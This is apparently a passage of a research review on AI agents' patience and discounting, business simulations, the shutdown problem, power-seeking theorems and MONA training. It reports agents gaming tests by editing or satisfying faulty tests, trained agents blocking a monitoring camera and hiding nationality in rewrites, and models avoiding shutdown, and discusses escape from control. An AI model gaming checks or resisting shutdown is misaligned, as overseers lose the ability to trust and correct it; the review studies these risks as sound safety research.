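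Their interpretation is plausible, but a single illustrative game can't rule out discounting. Suppose an asset costs 10 points and yields 3 points on each of six turns, starting now. An agent that discounts by 30 per cent a turn values the asset at 8.8 points and doesn't buy it. An agent that doesn't discount but expects a yield of only 1.5 points a turn values it at 9 and doesn't buy it either. If both agents were told the true yield, only the second would change its decision and buy the asset.

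Forgetting can have the same effect as a lack of foresight. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a startup for a simulated year but could see only their last 20 turns and any notes they had saved. About a third of clients offered attractive pay and then enlarged the job after the agent accepted it. Failing to identify these clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies, and using the notes was the strongest predictor of success. Greater patience would not help an agent that had lost its record of which clients to avoid.

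The successful agents also concentrated early on one or two clients. As those clients came to trust the agent, the work needed for later jobs fell by up to half. Only three of the 12 models turned their starting $200,000 into more than $1 million on average.

Low investment is not always a mistake. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025), agents chose in each of 100 rounds between bidding for paid work and training to improve their skills. The two highest earners, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, trained in only 2.9 and 1.9 per cent of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13 per cent and earned about a third less than the top earner. But Llama 4 Maverick, which never trained, earned the least of the eight models.

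Clients in the main experiment paid a flat fee regardless of quality. When Chiu and colleagues tied payment to quality, agents trained more. Researchers can therefore infer little about an agent's patience from how much it invests until they know how much investing would have earned.

Fixed rules beat most agents in two of these simulated businesses. All 16 models in *CEO-Bench* earned less than a rule-based program that made $15.8 million. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), four of five agents running 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days did worse than a rule for managing stock. A fixed rule has no time preference and makes no forecasts as it runs. But Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the *CEO-Bench* rule and reported the best, so their search supplied some of the foresight that the agents had to provide themselves.

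### Whether measured patience predicts conduct

A model can give patient answers on a questionnaire and still work carelessly. Ozer and Nti tested seven models on the Kirby questionnaire, and all seven were patient when nothing was added to the prompt. In a second study, five of them worked as coding agents on 20 small programming tasks. They could not complete any of the tasks honestly, because one of the five tests for each task contradicted its written specification. For example, a function was supposed to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

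The prompt told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but it also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Cheating meant editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one. The researchers later added the remaining two models. The table compares each model's cheating with whether the sentence about pressure had raised its discount rate, k, in a new conversation.

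| Model | Effect of the pressure sentence on k | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rise | 0 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 86 per cent |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rise | 69 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rise | 65 per cent |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | Rise | 100 per cent |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | None | 69 per cent |

Whether a model's discount rate, k, rose under pressure did not predict whether it cheated. Of the three models whose k did not rise, one never cheated and the other two usually did. Results were just as mixed among the four models whose k rose.

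Ozer and Nti correlated cheating with how often each model had said it would take a shortcut in hypothetical dilemmas, not with k itself. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, the rank correlation was 0.30, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few cases. Adding the two extra models lowered it to 0.08. GPT-5.6 had rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas.

The agents' cheating is better explained by their following the more prominent goal of passing every test than by a failure to notice the problem. In 97 per cent of the episodes with cheating, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. When the researchers told the agents that the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. In the matching conditions without this guidance, the five models that cheated had done so 88 per cent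 of the time.

This is strong evidence that the instructions mattered, but besides ranking two goals, the added text included instructions to leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict, and a statement that reporting such a conflict was acceptable. Any of these details may have helped.

Another variation added a later consequence to the prompt by warning that a human auditor would review every change after the task. Cheating fell from 97 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.6 and from 95 to 43 per cent for Kimi, but it barely changed for DeepSeek and Qwen. The warning may have made GPT-5.6 and Kimi consider the review, or it may have signalled that the operator disapproved of cheating.

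A history of repeated failure and criticism also changed how the models behaved, but had little effect on k. In the three of the original five models that cheated, it raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The coding tasks are still a poor test of whether discounting predicts behavior, because they did not offer a larger reward for waiting. A discount rate might predict behavior better where an agent must accept a real delay to get a better result. Early investment in a business is closer to that situation, and two of the models that answered the questionnaire, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also ran the simulated software company.

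DeepSeek went bankrupt by day 160 in all three runs. GPT-5.6 made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three used the same random seed. Two models are too few to show whether discount rates predict success, but a fixed discount rate can't explain why GPT-5.6's results varied so much between runs.

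## Patience, shutdown and goals with a time limit

An agent that cares about later outcomes has a reason to keep running until they occur. The patience that makes it choose a six-hour repair over a ten-minute restart could also make it resist an operator who wants to stop it in the third hour. Some researchers have therefore considered making agents short-sighted.

### What an agent would give up to avoid shutdown

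In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent might leave the button alone because interfering takes time and computing power it could spend on its task. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that this won't restrain a patient agent.

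The theorem represents how far the agent achieves its goals at each step as a number, called its utility. It has four general conditions:

- The agent's preference between two outcomes does not depend on what else is on offer.
- The agent is indifferent between two runs with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- The agent can compare any two outcomes, preferring one or being indifferent (completeness).
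- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

The agent must also be patient in at least one case, meaning that it accepts some early loss for a larger gain later, and refuses some early gain that would lead to a larger loss later. Thornley proves that such an agent would accept an early loss either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the larger the loss it would accept.

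In Thornley's example, an agent's goal is to discover facts. If it is patient enough to be useful, it should prefer finding no facts at step one and 101 at step two to finding 50 at step one and none at step two. Now suppose it will shut down before step two unless it spends all of step one preventing the shutdown. If it allows the shutdown, it finds 50 facts and stops, which it values no more than finding 50 facts at step one and none at step two. It therefore prefers to prevent the shutdown and find 101 facts at step two.

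An exponential discounter would make this choice if its δ per step were above 50/101, or about 0.495. With more steps ahead, it would give up more facts now. The table shows the most facts an agent would give up now to avoid shutdown at the next step, if it expected to find ten facts at every later step.

| δ per step | Task with no end | Task with ten steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
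| 0.9 | 90 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 95 |
| 1 | No limit | 100 |

An impatient agent would give up less work to avoid shutdown than a patient one, but even at a δ of 0.5 it would give up a full step's work. A time limit on the task also reduces the amount of work an agent would give up, even if the agent doesn't discount at all.

Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach but not a complete solution. An agent with no patience would look only one action ahead and seem to be "flailing wildly", while any agent patient enough to be useful would sacrifice something to influence the shutdown button. The approach works only if people can make interference require a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

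Impatience gives more protection when shutdown is a continuing risk than when it is imminent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that can accept a one-off loss of reward to escape human control and then collect its reward with no risk of shutdown. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and the risk is 1 per cent per step. Removing the risk is worth about 50 to an agent with a δ of 0.99, but only about 0.8 to one with a δ of 0.9. The second agent would have little reason to prepare an elaborate escape, though it might still block a shutdown that was about to happen.

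These calculations assume that the agent expects good results from continuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's related theorem leaves out the operator's request to stop. Such a request is evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has another reason to comply. If the fact-finding agent learned that its next step would do more harm than 101 facts were worth, it would prefer to stop, and greater patience would strengthen that preference.

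### Why patient agents might keep their options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies whether agents would avoid shutdown under many different goals. Its agents perfectly maximise discounted reward, so for them γ is a time preference. The paper calls γ the "discount rate", but a γ near 1 means almost no discounting.

Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or pass through a corridor to one of two rooms, where it can stay forever. Each state gives a fixed reward per step, and no two states give the same reward. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so shutdown is better in half of the possible orderings of the rewards. As γ approaches 1, the single step in the corridor stops mattering. Shutdown is then best only if its reward exceeds those of all the rooms, which happens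 in a third of the orderings with two rooms and one in a thousand with 999.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. Some of their other results hold for every γ but require symmetries that few environments have. They conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, the best strategies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

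Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained models are rarely optimal and that developers try to choose good goals instead of picking them at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that are not optimal.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation. It takes a reward function that favours shutdown there and swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the new function favours staying on. If the agent was equally likely to have learned either function, shutdown is no more likely than staying on, and it becomes less likely as more states that the agent can revisit are added.

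Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because models apply what they learn to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

A second paper by Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), challenges the method of counting goals. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Counting would predict that most agents choose Dreamland, although it amounts to shutdown. If a capable agent would recognise this and value all the Dreamland states alike, then the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour even before the change.

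This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts for a particular model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also argues that such results have limited predictive value, but that they would be more predictive if agents got the chance to acquire near-absolute power. The dispute is mostly about which goals agents will have. If an agent's goal does favour staying on, the agent would still give up more to do so if it discounted the future less.

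### The dangers of impatience

Making an agent impatient about everything would create other risks. With a δ of 0.9 per step, a harm of 100 that arrives 50 steps later counts as about 0.5 now, so the agent would accept it for an immediate gain of 1. It would restart the failed import every night instead of repairing it. It might also act before a reviewer could approve a risky change, even though asking first is often worth the wait.

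A goal that ends with the task has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent's only goal is to deliver correct sales figures for Friday's meeting. It has no reason to resist shutdown after the meeting, but it also has no reason to avoid a quick fix that will corrupt Monday's figures. Before the meeting, it could still have a strong reason to resist shutdown.

An agent whose discount rate falls with delay can also be in conflict with its later self. If it foresees a preference reversal, it has a reason to use a commitment device. It could give up its own access to the restart command, which might be harmless. But it could also schedule the repair so that nobody, including the operator, could cancel it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether language model agents do this.

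### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA*, researchers at Google DeepMind propose a way to limit how far ahead training makes an agent plan without making it disregard the future. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards of later steps. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives it credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later.

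Suppose restarting the import brings an immediate reward of 2 because today's figures arrive, while starting to trace the fault brings none. The overseer gives restarting an approval of 3 and tracing an approval of 8. The agent receives 5 in total for restarting and 8 for tracing, so it learns to begin the long repair. Rewards from later steps do not count toward either total.

The researchers prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not its later states and rewards. By the same reasoning, training would not reward the agent for blocking a shutdown just to collect more reward later, unless the overseer approved of the blocking itself.

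The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks in which an agent could cheat over several steps.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Simple tests that a poor program could pass | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Nationality hidden in the tone of the rewrite | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
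| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Camera blocked, then both blocks pushed in | One block pushed in |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, so ignoring nationality lowered the score. The model with ordinary training described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the teacher's nationality to English, it wrote that the same income and expenses left "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced its score but did not affect the MONA model's.

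In the block-pushing task, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the overseer's approval was inaccurate, however, an agent with too short a horizon could not complete the task. At some intermediate horizons, the agent still performed well without cheating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the original difference between the two training methods on this task. It also stresses that short-sightedness alone does not prevent cheating, because an agent can still learn cheats that are rewarded immediately. For example, MONA would not stop a model from writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect.

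The approval must also be a prediction, not a report of what happened. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of a model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone, because this influenced the copy's decision.

The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. The researchers give the example of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. The programming task shows that a lower measured reward need not mean worse work, but it does when the reward is accurate. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.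 They also warned that a model could have long-term goals from other sources, such as a character its developers had given it.

### Patience for the user and indifference to the agent's own future

An assistant can give full weight to what happens to a user next year without valuing its own operation next year. Economists who study testing separate the tester's patience from that of the party being tested. In *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), the tester's patience determines how long it will wait for information, while the tested party's patience affects its incentive to manipulate the result. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) finds that a more patient tested party cares more about staying in the relationship and less about the immediate cost of faking good performance.

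An agent that doesn't value its own future can still care whether it is shut down. If the user needs the import repaired and only this agent can do it, the agent has a reason to stay on for the user's sake. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The reason weakens if a colleague or another agent could finish the repair from the first agent's notes.

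One proposal removes a patient agent's reason to prefer longer runs by giving up completeness, one of the conditions of Thornley's Third Theorem. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's ideas to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent could still prefer finding 101 facts at step two to finding 50 at step one when both runs last two steps. But it would have no preference between finding 101 facts in a two-step run and finding 50 in a run that ends after one step. It could therefore be perfectly patient within a run without preferring a longer one.

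Cullen and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the run. The trained agents chose almost evenly between the available run lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also links incomplete preferences to safe shutdown.

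Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long run, while a neutral one would choose at random and collect 5.5 coins on average. If the restart and the repair each ended the run, the neutral agent would also choose between them at random. A developer could avoid this by making the run last equally long after either choice.

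In MONA, the overseer can reward the agent through approval for a repair that will help the user next month, but the training gives the agent no credit for its own later rewards. The agent is therefore only as patient on the user's behalf as the overseer is, and the overseer has to recognise which actions will help.

### What choices about money leave out

The experiments on money do not measure how much a model values its own continued operation. No option in EconEvals or the Kirby questionnaire makes the model run for longer. A model with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year could therefore be completely indifferent to shutdown or strongly prefer to avoid it.

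Researchers who alter models' internal activity also treat short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction as separate behaviours. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) illustrates short-sightedness with a choice between one dollar now and two next week. For willingness to accept correction, it asks whether the model agrees to a change in its own behaviour.

Direct tests of shutdown are more informative, but they don't isolate patience. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, 13 models solved a series of mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4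 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

These results better fit a model that is trying to finish its assigned task than one that values its own future, because the added instructions changed what the user wanted but not how long the model could have kept running. GPT-5's discount rate in EconEvals would not have predicted its resistance or its compliance.

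To measure an agent's patience about its own future operation, researchers would have to keep the user's outcome the same and vary how long the agent could run if it avoided shutdown. They could adapt *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. If agents resisted shutdown more when they had more steps to gain, even though another agent would finish the work equally well, that would be evidence that they valued their own continued operation.
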